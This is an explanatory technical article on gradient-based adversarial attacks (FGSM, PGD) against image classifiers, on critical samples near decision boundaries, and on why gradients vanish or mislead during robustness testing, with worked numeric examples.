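# Finding adversarial examples near decision boundaries with noisy gradient methods

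## Decision boundaries and gradient attacks

A gradient attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier assign it to a different class. A classifier sorts inputs such as images into a fixed list of classes, and in nearly all of this research it is a neural network, a function whose many internal numbers are set by training on examples. The attacker computes how strongly the network's output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, shifts the input accordingly, and usually repeats. Researchers run these attacks to test how robust a network is and to learn how close the data lie to the points where the assigned class changes.

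Much of the field goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which posed the search for adversarial examples as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change to an image that moves it into a chosen class. Gradient attacks search for such changes with little computation, but they stop where the gradient is zero. Noisy gradient methods add random numbers to the steps to keep the search moving. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, Langevin adversarial sample search, to count the data points near a decision boundary.

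### From scores to a predicted class

A classifier takes a list of n numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_n), and returns k raw outputs called logits, z_1 to z_k, one for each class. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, n is 784 and each entry of x is the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

Logits can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

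p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))

Researchers treat p_i as the probability that the input belongs to class i. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the predicted class is the same whether one uses the logits or the probabilities.

Training and attacks both need a single number that measures how badly the network does on a given class y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y. The loss is near zero when p_y is close to one and grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. Training changes the network to lower the loss on the correct class, while an attacker changes the input to raise that loss with the network fixed.

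*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs where at least two classes share the highest score. The network's last layer computes the logits as linear functions of the features from the earlier layers, so the boundary between any two classes is a hyperplane in feature space, as *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) explains. In input space, the earlier layers can bend this boundary into almost any shape.

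The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. It is positive away from the boundary and zero on it. During an attack, it helps to keep using the class the network predicted for the original input, so that the margin turns negative once the search crosses the boundary.

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the margin, which is a difference between scores, from the distance to the decision boundary. Multiplying every logit by ten makes every margin ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary. Converting a margin to a distance requires knowing how fast the margin falls as the input moves. The gradient provides this information as a list of n slopes, one for each coordinate of the input.

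A case with two pixels and two classes, A and B, shows all of these quantities at once. Let the logits be

z_A = 2x_1 and z_B = −x_1 + x_2 + 0.8

and let the input be x = (0.5, 0.4). The logits are 1.0 and 0.7, so the predicted class is A. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.574, and the loss on A is 0.554. The margin is 3x_1 − x_2 − 0.8, which comes to 0.3 at this input, and the decision boundary is the straight line on which that expression is zero. The gradient of the margin is (3, −1) at every point of the plane.

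### Adversarial examples and the box

An attacker who could change the input without limit would always succeed by replacing it with a picture of something else. Changes are therefore usually restricted to a box of radius r around the original, which contains all inputs in which no coordinate differs from the original by more than r. In the example, with r = 0.1, the box is the square in which x_1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x_2 between 0.3 and 0.5. The box is called an L-infinity ball because the L-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one coordinate. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe it as a limit on how much each pixel may change, with no limit on how many pixels may change. They add that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. The box is mathematically convenient because how far one coordinate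 moves doesn't affect how far the others can move.

Papers differ in how they define a successful attack. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found that some compare the network's answer on the changed input with its answer on the original, some with the true label of the original, and some with the true label of the changed input. They prefer the last, because only a mismatch with that label guarantees that the network got the changed input wrong. All three definitions agree when the network classifies the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label.

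An adversarial example can be defined by comparing the network's prediction with either the correct label or its prediction for the original input. These definitions differ when the network misclassifies the original input. Carlini and Wagner use the correct label, and they point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker free to pick the easiest wrong class needs no change in 20% of cases. Those unchanged inputs count as adversarial examples even though there may be no decision boundary near them, so this definition is unsuitable for studying boundaries. From here on, an adversarial example is an input inside the box whose predicted class differs from that of the original input, whether or not either prediction is correct.

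Arpit and colleagues use the same definition and credit it to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The credit looks slightly misplaced, because that paper starts from a correctly classified image and requires the perturbed image's predicted label to differ from the true class. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) explicitly recommends basing attacks on the predicted label, because a network trained on images perturbed using the true label scored much higher on such images than on clean ones. The perturbation had leaked the label into the image, and the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label.

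### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Suppose the margin is a linear function of the input, w·x + b, as it is in the example. A perturbation δ changes it by

w_1δ_1 + w_2δ_2 + … + w_nδ_n

and the box allows each δ_i to lie anywhere between −r and r. Each term depends on its own δ_i and on nothing else, so the attacker can make each one as low as possible separately. The lowest value of w_iδ_i is −r|w_i|, which δ_i = −r·sign(w_i) achieves. Added up, the margin falls by r times the sum of the absolute slopes, a sum that mathematicians write ‖w‖₁ and call the L1 norm. No point in the box does better.

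In the example, w = (3, −1), so the best step lowers x_1 by r and raises x_2 by r. With r = 0.1, the step reaches (0.4, 0.5), a corner of the square, where the logits are 0.8 and 0.9. The margin falls by 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4, from 0.3 to −0.1, and the predicted class becomes B. With r = 0.05, the margin would fall by only 0.2 and the class would stay A. The step first reaches the boundary at r = 0.3 / 4 = 0.075, which is also the L-infinity distance from the input to the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the box therefore contains no adversarial example if this step fails to cross the boundary. With more classes, one would have to repeat the calculation for each other class.

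Keeping only the signs of the slopes gives a larger fall within the box than following the gradient itself, because the sign step uses the full allowance for x_2. A gradient step scaled to fit the box is (−r, +r/3), which gives a fall of 3.33r instead of 4r. At r = 0.08, the gradient step gives a fall of 0.267 and leaves the class at A, while the sign step gives a fall of 0.32 and crosses the boundary. The gradient's direction is best when the limit is on straight-line distance.

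Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, carried this argument over to neural networks by treating the loss as if it were linear around the input. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x' = x + r·sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and y, under the definition above, is the class predicted for the original input. The sign is now a plus because the attacker raises a loss instead of lowering a margin. With two classes, raising the loss also lowers the margin. In the example, the gradient of the loss on A is (−1.28, 0.43), with signs −1 and +1, which gives the same step as before. With more classes, the loss gradient is a sum of the directions towards all the other classes, each weighted by its probability, so it may not point towards the nearest boundary.

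FGSM needs only one gradient, which backpropagation (the standard procedure for computing slopes through a network) computes in a single pass. A box in 784 dimensions has 2^784 corners, and FGSM picks one without evaluating the others. For a box of radius r in n dimensions, the linear prediction for the change is r·m·n, where m is the average absolute slope, so the attack gets stronger as the number of dimensions grows. In the example, r is 0.1, m is 2 and n is 2, which gives a predicted change of 0.4. An image of 784 pixels with the same radius and average slope would give 156.8.

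By contrast, random noise with a mean of zero has no effect on a linear score on average, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. The four corners of the example's square change the margin by −0.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.4, and only one of them changes the class.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging point in the box exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at r = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. At the same radius, a neural network classifying all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4%, which is good evidence that the linear approximation is also useful for nonlinear models, though it is not exact for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network,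 and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gradient at the starting point can therefore become inaccurate partway through the step.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again, and take another. Kurakin and colleagues did this with FGSM, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name comes from minimising a function; an attacker who raises the loss is descending on its negative. With α for the step size, the update is

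x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

where Π returns any point that has left the box to the nearest point inside it. For a box this means clipping, that is, setting each coordinate that has gone too far to the nearest end of its allowed interval.

The gradient should be evaluated at the current point x_t. Mądry and colleagues write it at the fixed x, which is probably a slip, because every step would then head for the same corner and the method would be a slow version of FGSM. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) evaluates it at x_t and uses typical settings of 20 steps, each a quarter of the radius.

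With r = 0.1 and α = 0.04 the two-pixel example runs as follows.

| Step | Point before the return | Point after the return | z_A | z_B | Margin of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.40) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.44) | (0.46, 0.44) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.48) | (0.42, 0.48) | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.52) | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

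The class changes at step 2, inside the box, so an attacker who only wants an adversarial example can stop there. Step 3 overshoots the box on both coordinates, and moving back into it puts the search on the corner that FGSM reached in one step. Any further step would end on the same corner. On a linear classifier, the only advantage of repeating the step is a slightly smaller change to the input.

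Taking more steps can make an attack on a deep network much more effective. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 image networks with short and long runs of PGD, limiting straight-line (L2) distance in their main test instead of using a box. ViT-B/16 kept its answer on 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly when the attack had 10 steps, but on only 8.4% when it had 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the drop was only 2.0 percentage points. The first gradient was evidently a poor guide for ViT-B/16 and a fair one for DINO ViT-S/16, and repeated steps could correct a poor guide.

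Taking the sign of the gradient compensates for small slopes but not for slopes of exactly zero. The sign function ignores size, so a slope of 0.000001 moves a coordinate by the same α as a slope of 100. A slope of zero has a sign of zero, so the coordinate doesn't move. If all n slopes are zero, the point stays where it is, no matter how many more steps the attack takes.

The gradient cannot be zero in the two-pixel example, where the margin's slopes are 3 and −1 everywhere. It can be zero in a network, sometimes only because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, as *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains. Huang and colleagues exclude images whose starting gradient is zero, which is reasonable for comparing networks but doesn't help someone who needs an answer for every image. A zero gradient gives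 the search no direction to follow, but it describes the slope at only one point, and the box around that point may still contain an adversarial example.

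## What makes a sample critical

A data point is critical when the box around it contains an adversarial example. Arpit and colleagues write the condition for a classifier with outputs f_1 to f_k. A point x in the dataset is a critical sample if there is some point x̂ with

argmax_i f_i(x) ≠ argmax_j f_j(x̂) and ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r

Argmax picks the class with the highest score, so the first condition requires the two predicted classes to differ. The second requires x̂ to be inside the box. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes this box as having side 2r, since each coordinate can move by r in either direction.

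The critical sample ratio, or CSR, of a dataset D is

CSR(r) = (number of critical samples in D) / (number of points in D)

Arpit and colleagues introduced critical samples to estimate how densely decision boundaries run through the region where the data lie, which they took as a sign of how complex the learned function is. The definition needs no true labels, so it applies equally to unlabelled data and to data with random labels. An attack that counts only if the network misclassifies the changed input does need that input's true label, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that such labels usually don't exist.

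A CSR is hard to interpret without its r, because the ratio depends on the size of the box. Enlarging the box cannot remove an adversarial example, so the ratio never falls as r grows. It is 0 at r = 0 and reaches 1 once the boxes are large enough, provided the classifier predicts at least two classes somewhere. Arpit and colleagues used r = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) used 8 on the same scale, about 27 times as much, but it studied networks trained to resist attacks. In fragile networks every point may lie close to a boundary, and at a radius that large the CSR would be near 1 for all these networks and could not be used to compare them.

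### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, simple arithmetic settles whether a point is critical. Let the classifier predict one class where w·x + b is positive and the other where it is negative. As the derivation of FGSM showed, a box of radius r lets the score change by at most r‖w‖₁, and the best corner achieves that. Reaching the boundary takes a change of |w·x + b|, so the L-infinity distance to it is

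d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives the same formula by growing a cube around x until a corner touches the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the margin is 0.3 and the slopes are 3 and −1, so the distance is again 0.3 / (3 + 1) = 0.075, and the point is critical at r = 0.1 but not at r = 0.05. For straight-line distance, the divisor is the ordinary length of w, so the distance is 0.3 / √10, or about 0.095. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) derives the general rule, in which each way of measuring a perturbation has a matching norm for w.

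With more than two classes, the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest distance at which any other class would overtake the predicted one. The class with the second-highest score need not be the closest. Suppose A leads B by 1 and C by 2, and the absolute slopes sum to 2 for the lead over B and 20 for the lead over C. B overtakes A at a distance of 1/2 = 0.5, and C overtakes A at 2/20 = 0.1, so the boundary with C is nearest.

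Deep networks have no comparable formula for the distance to the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues describe the exact distance as intractable in general, so researchers search the box around the sample instead.

### What criticality does not measure

Whether a sample is critical does not depend on whether it is classified correctly. If the true class of the two-pixel input is B, the classifier's prediction of A is wrong, but the point is still not critical at r = 0.05. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this difference affects a whole dataset. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between narrow stripes. With ten stripes of width 0.1 and r = 0.1, a classifier that is always right has a boundary within r of every point, so its CSR is 1. A classifier that always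 predicts the same class is wrong half the time, but it has no boundary, so its CSR is 0.

Diochnos and colleagues work out a similar case for strings of bits, measuring distance by the number of bits flipped. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" only when ten particular bits are all 1, and the true rule is the same. By their formula, an attacker allowed five flips can change the classifier's answer on 638 of every 1,024 random strings, or 62%, but the new answer is always correct because the classifier matches the true rule.

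Low confidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a point to be critical. Multiplying both logits in the two-pixel example by ten raises the probability of class A from 0.574 to 0.953 but leaves the boundary in place, so the point is still critical at r = 0.1. If the logits are instead 0.1 and 0 throughout the box, the point is not critical, even though the classifier gives its answer a probability of only 0.525.

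Confidence is more firmly linked to distance from a decision boundary when that distance is measured in the space of a network's last-layer features. For one vision transformer, a type of image network, *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) calculates that an input within 0.42 of a boundary in that space cannot have a top probability above 60%, while a distance of at least 5.07 guarantees a top probability of at least 90%. However, a tiny change to an image can move its features a long way, so these bounds do not show whether the image is critical.

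A point with a large margin can still be close to the boundary if the score falls steeply. The two-pixel input has a margin of 0.3 and is 0.075 from the boundary. A point with a margin of 3 and slopes that add up to 100 is only 0.03 away, if the slopes stay the same all the way to the boundary. At r = 0.05, only the second point is critical, even though its margin is larger.

Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a cut-off on the margin can separate critical points from the rest at every radius only if margins and distances to the decision boundary rank all points in the same order. They compared the two rankings for robustly trained networks on 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. The rankings agreed well for most networks, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, but less well for two. The margin is therefore a useful warning that takes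 little compute for many such networks, but one has to check it for each network. The distances were estimates from an attack that looks for the nearest boundary point.

A sample is critical if its distance to the decision boundary is below r, however far below. With r = 0.1, samples at distances of 0.001 and 0.099 are both critical, and a sample at 0.101 is not. Two datasets can therefore have the same critical sample ratio (CSR) but very different distances. If one has samples at 0.01 and 0.5 and the other at 0.09 and 0.11, both have a CSR of 50% at r = 0.1, but their average distances are 0.255 and 0.1. With every sample's distance, one could compute the CSR at any radius, not only at r = 0.1.

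*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines robust accuracy as the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted class stays the same throughout the box. The measure uses true labels, so every misclassified image lowers it.

Suppose a network classifies eight of ten images correctly. Three of those eight are critical, and so is one of the two misclassified images. The CSR is 40% and the robust accuracy is 50%. They don't add up to 100% because one image is misclassified but not critical. Zhang and colleagues split the images that count against robust accuracy into misclassified images, here 20%, and correctly classified images near a boundary, here 30%. Only the second group consists entirely of critical samples.

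### When adversarial examples exist but are extremely rare

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, one for each pixel in each of three colours. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has a margin with a slope of +1 or −1 for every input, and the margin for one image is 50. Let r be 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose every input is far enough from 0 and 1 that the limits of the scale have no effect.

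The best corner of the box lowers the margin by 3,072 × 0.03 = 92.16, from 50 to −42.16. The predicted class changes, so the image is critical. Its distance to the boundary is 50 / 3,072, or about 0.016, just over half the radius. FGSM reaches the best corner in one step.

Now choose a point uniformly at random from the box. Each input moves by an amount between −0.03 and 0.03, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03 / √3 ≈ 0.0173. The moves are independent, so their variances add, and the total shift in the margin has a standard deviation of

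√3,072 × 0.0173 ≈ 0.96

Changing the class takes a shift of 50, or 52 standard deviations. The chance that a random draw produces this shift is below 1 in 10^196 by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded numbers. Choosing only among the corners raises the standard deviation to about 1.66, but the same bound applies, so no feasible number of random draws would find the change.

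The fall at the best corner grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the typical random shift grows only with the square root of that number, because random moves mostly cancel. In this example, the box would need a radius of about 0.72, roughly 44 times the distance to the boundary, for about 1.5% of random points to change class. Franceschi and colleagues prove that for typical linear classifiers this factor is on the order of √n, or about 55 here. In tests on 200 photographs, their estimate also predicted well how much random noise VGG-19, a deep image network, could tolerate, so the gap is evidently not limited to linear classifiers.

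The factor shrinks when few inputs matter. Franceschi and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that uses only one input, where random noise does about as well as a deliberate attack. If the slope is 1 and r = 0.03, an image with a margin of 0.01 changes class at a third of all points in the box. This image and the one with the margin of 50 are equally critical, because an image is critical if its box contains any adversarial example. Methods that sample perturbations are better suited to estimating the probability of a label change in the box, which is a separate quantity.

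### Why a measured ratio is a lower bound

One adversarial example proves that a point is critical. Anyone can verify it by checking that no coordinate has moved by more than r and that the classifier labels the two inputs differently. Proving that a point is not critical requires ruling out every other point in the box, so a failed search that checks only some of them is not a proof. A linear classifier with two classes is an exception, because if moving to the best corner of the box doesn't change the label, no other point in the box will.

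In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) make the gap explicit with a function that fails only on a set occupying a fraction ε of the search region. A search that draws N independent uniform points misses the set with probability (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.000001 and N = 1,000, it misses 99.9% of the time. Their proposition also covers searches that choose each point based on earlier ones, although the proof treats only independent draws. The extension is plausible, since the function returns the same value everywhere outside the set and so gives a search no guidance until it hits the set. They add that a failed search would be informative if the set had a known minimum size or the search were provably exhaustive. The set in the 3,072-input example has a known size, but it is far too small for this to help a random search.

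Counting the points where a search succeeds therefore gives

measured CSR ≤ true CSR

for the dataset in question. Arpit and colleagues define the ratio in words as the fraction of points "for which we can find" a critical sample, which makes the value depend on the search, in their case LASS. The inequality holds for any search, as long as the program checks the box and the predicted class correctly. One can tighten the bound by running several searches and counting every point on which at least one succeeds. The same reasoning makes a measured robust accuracy an upper bound on the true one, and the distance to any adversarial example found an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

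Lower bounds are hard to compare. If a search finds critical samples at 20% of the points for one network and 30% for another, the true ratios might still be 50% and 30%, because the first network may be harder to search. We can conclude that the second has more critical samples only if we have reason to think the search misses about as much on both.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measures how much a gradient attack can miss. Its program either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. To do this, it represents each unit that could be either on or off within the box as a binary variable. The paper compares this program with PGD on networks that classify handwritten digits. The four networks below share one design, and each was trained to withstand attacks at the radius shown. The error rates use true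 labels, so they include images that the network misclassified from the start. Subtracting those leaves the correctly classified critical samples, and the last column gives the share of them that PGD found.

| Radius | Error on unchanged images | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Share of correctly classified critical samples found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
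| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

At r = 0.1 the PGD count is a fairly tight bound, but at r = 0.4 it misses more than 40% of the critical samples. The network changes along with the radius, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the larger box.

Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the box. The linear example suggests why. If the 3,072-input image had a margin of 92 instead of 50, it would still be critical, but only points extremely close to the best corner would change class. The differences between such a point and the corner, summed over all inputs, could total at most 0.16.

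## Where gradients vanish, and why

An attacker who computes a gradient of zero needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss L with respect to the input is

∇L = (∂L/∂z_1)∇z_1 + … + (∂L/∂z_k)∇z_k

Each ∇z_i lists the slopes of one logit, which the trained network fixes. The weights ∂L/∂z_i depend on the loss, which the attacker is free to change. The computed gradient can fail in four ways:

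- At a stationary point, the gradient is zero at one input but not at the inputs around it.
- On a plateau, it is zero throughout a region, because units are inactive or because the network contains an operation that is constant in pieces.
- When the softmax is very confident, the exact weights are tiny, and the computer rounds them to zero.
- A gradient can be non-zero but misleading, so that following it doesn't lead to the adversarial examples in the box.

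Gradient masking occurs when gradients are zero or misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby. It makes a network look more robust than it is and causes critical samples to be undercounted. Some methods keep the search inside the box with a change of variables, which also creates zero gradients, regardless of the network.

A small gradient doesn't harm a sign step unless one of its components rounds to exactly zero or is so small that rounding errors determine its sign.

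### Stationary points

Arpit and colleagues added noise to FGSM because of stationary points. They point out that a training point might have a zero gradient but a large second derivative, in which case the prediction changes sharply a short distance away.

A classifier with one input and three classes can show this. Let u be the change in the input, and let the logits be

z_A = 0, z_B = s(2u − 1) and z_C = s(−20u − 2)

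where s sets the overall scale. At u = 0 the predicted class is A. B overtakes A at u = 0.5 and C overtakes A at u = −0.1, whatever the value of s, so the input is critical at r = 0.2. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on A at u = 0 is s(2p_B − 20p_C). If s = ln 10, or about 2.30, p_B is exactly ten times p_C and the two terms cancel. The second derivative is about 21, so a step in either direction would raise the loss, but FGSM stays where it is.

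A different loss solves this problem. If the attacker raises z_C − z_A and ignores B, the slope is −20s at every point, and the search reaches C at u = −0.1.

In a network with smooth units, all the logits can have zero slope at the same point. Suppose the margin is 0.1 − 50u², where u is the displacement from that point. The margin is flat at u = 0 and reaches zero at u = ±0.045. Changing the loss doesn't help, because its gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' slopes, which are all zero. The search has to move off the point first, but a displacement of just 0.001 is enough to give a usable gradient.

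Arpit and colleagues trained networks of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logits are linear within each of many pieces of the input space, so they have no curvature except where pieces meet. A stationary point inside a piece therefore requires the classes' contributions to the gradient to cancel, as in the example, but in hundreds or thousands of coordinates at once. That seems very unlikely at a data point, so plateaus and rounding are more plausible sources of zero gradients in these networks.

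### Plateaus

An inactive ReLU has zero output and zero slope. If every unit in one layer is inactive and the network has no path around that layer, small changes in the input don't change the logits.

A piecewise-constant operation also makes the gradient zero, even if every unit is active. Suppose the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. The margins at the input (0.5, 0.4) and at the corner (0.4, 0.5) stay the same, so the input is still critical at r = 0.1, but the gradient is now zero wherever it exists. To reach class B, the search has to lower the first pixel and raise the second, each by more than 0.05. The gradient doesn't indicate either direction, and changing the loss doesn't help, because every logit has a slope of zero.

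The nearest experimental evidence is in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which attacks a defended image network whose output jumps as the input changes. The network's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size lowered this to 32.38%. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, lowered it to 20.44% with 5,000 queries per image, and to 8.0% on 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts.

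This network's slopes can be non-zero between jumps, so it is not a pure plateau. But the slope at the current point describes the network's output only up to the nearest jump, and the adversarial examples evidently often lay beyond one.

### Rounding in a confident softmax

The cross-entropy loss on class y can be written in terms of the logits:

L = −z_y + ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_k))

Differentiating gives a weight of p_y − 1 for the logit of class y and a weight of p_i for every other logit. The gradient with respect to the input is therefore

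∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where the sum runs over the classes other than y. The weights always add up to zero.

With two classes and a margin of m, p_y is 1/(1 + e^−m), and the two weights are equal and opposite, each with a size of about e^−m when m is large. That size is 4.5 × 10^−5 at a margin of 10 and 1.9 × 10^−22 at a margin of 50. In exact arithmetic, weights this small would not change a sign step.

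Computers store such numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. These formats can represent very small numbers, but not very small differences between numbers near 1. In the 32-bit format fp32, the next number after 1 is 1 + 1.19 × 10^-7. Adding a positive number smaller than half that gap to 1 gives 1.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain how limited floating-point precision affects the gradient. Standard implementations subtract the largest logit from all the logits, so the softmax denominator becomes 1 + e^−m. Once e^−m is too small to change the 1, the computed p_y is exactly 1, and the weight p_y − 1 is exactly zero. The other weights stay nonzero because the program never adds 1 to their numerators. They become zero only when they underflow, meaning they are smaller than the smallest number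 the format can hold.

| Format | Weight on the predicted class rounds to zero above a margin of | Other weights underflow above a margin of |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16-bit) | 5.5 | about 88 |
| fp32 (32-bit) | 16.6 | 88 to 103 |
| fp64 (64-bit) | 36.7 | about 744 |

The underflow figure for fp32 is a range because some programs keep subnormal numbers, which are extra small and have fewer significant digits, while others set them to zero. Yu and colleagues give limits of 103 for fp32 and 744 for fp64 for programs that keep subnormals.

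*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fp32 rounding threshold as 23 ln 2, or about 16, using the whole gap between 1 and the next larger fp32 number. Barron and colleagues use half that gap, which gives 16.6 and is correct for a computer that rounds to the nearest number.

The bf16 threshold is low enough to matter for ordinary images, since a margin of 5.5 corresponds to a probability of 99.6% for the classifier's answer. An attacker who runs the network in bf16 should therefore compute the loss in a more precise format.

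Barron and colleagues define the margin as the target logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits, which equals the ordinary margin when there are two classes. Their example has three classes with logits of 9, −9 and −9, and the first is the target. The ordinary margin is 18, and theirs is 18 − ln 2, or 17.3, which is above the fp32 threshold. Each of the two small exponentials is e^−18, or 1.52 × 10^-8.

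| | Weight on z_1 | Weight on z_2 | Weight on z_3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −3.05 × 10^-8 | 1.52 × 10^-8 | 1.52 × 10^-8 | 3.05 × 10^-8 |
| Standard fp32 | 0 | 1.52 × 10^-8 | 1.52 × 10^-8 | 0 |

The exact gradient is proportional to ∇z_2 + ∇z_3 − 2∇z_1, but the computed one is proportional to ∇z_2 + ∇z_3. A sign attack based on the computed gradient still raises the two losing logits, but it doesn't account for its effect on the winning one. Suppose the input has three pixels with the following slopes.

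| Pixel | Slope of z_1 | Slope of z_2 | Slope of z_3 | Exact direction | Computed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −8 | +2 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 1 | +8 | +4 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

Between the two thresholds, the computed gradient is nonzero but has the wrong sign for the first pixel. Raising that pixel raises the scores of classes 2 and 3 a little and the score of class 1 a lot. A full step with the exact signs lowers class 1's lead over class 2 by 10r, while a full step with the computed signs lowers it by only 2r.

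The distortion does not always change the signs. If we multiply both logits of the two-pixel example by 60, the margin is 18 and the weight on z_A rounds to zero. The exact direction (−3, 1) and the computed direction (−1, 1) have the same signs, so FGSM still reaches the correct corner. If we multiply by 350, the margin is 105, both weights are zero, and FGSM doesn't move, even though the scaling doesn't move the boundary.

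Rounding also causes errors just below the threshold. At a margin of 16.1, the exact weight is 1.02 × 10^-7, but the fp32 result is 1.19 × 10^-7, 17% too large. The weights on the other classes stay accurate, so the terms no longer balance.

Barron and colleagues repair the calculation by never adding 1 to the small exponentials. Their program computes the weight on the target class as the negative of the sum of the other weights, which stays accurate down to underflow. They tested it only in training, but attacks use the same gradient formula. Liu and colleagues fixed a related instability in training by converting only the logits and the loss to fp64. In an attack, that would raise the rounding threshold to 36.7, but weights too small for fp32 would still become zero when backpropagated through an fp32 network.

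### Zero gradients in ordinary networks

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found such large margins even in networks with ordinary training, which were not designed to block attacks. The networks decided whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot, using greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. They classified clean images of blank and filled bubbles correctly at least 99.9% of the time.

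Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with r = 0.031 on images of 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles, and checked whether the gradient was entirely zero at the first step. For ResNet-20, it was zero on all 1,000 images, so FGSM would find no critical samples among them, however many there were. For a network with three convolutional layers, it was zero on all 500 marked bubbles and none of the empty ones. For a linear classifier, it was never zero.

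The result for the empty bubbles fits the two thresholds well. The three-layer network gave the wrong class an average probability of 1.4 × 10^-21, which corresponds to a margin of about 48. This is between the thresholds of 16.6 and 88, so the gradient should be distorted but non-zero, and counting zero gradients would miss the problem.

Harder training data greatly reduced the number of zero gradients in one network but barely changed it in the other. Mahmood and colleagues trained new copies of both networks with 423,703 additional images close to the border between marked and unmarked. The number of zero gradients at the first step fell from 1,000 to 179 for ResNet-20, but only from 500 to 498 for the three-layer network.

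The masking was detectable without inspecting gradients, because the attacks gave two results that could not occur with a perfect search. Some networks kept a robust accuracy above zero even when the attacker could change the image without limit. For another network, VGG-16, the attack's success did not rise steadily with the radius.

### Gradients that mislead

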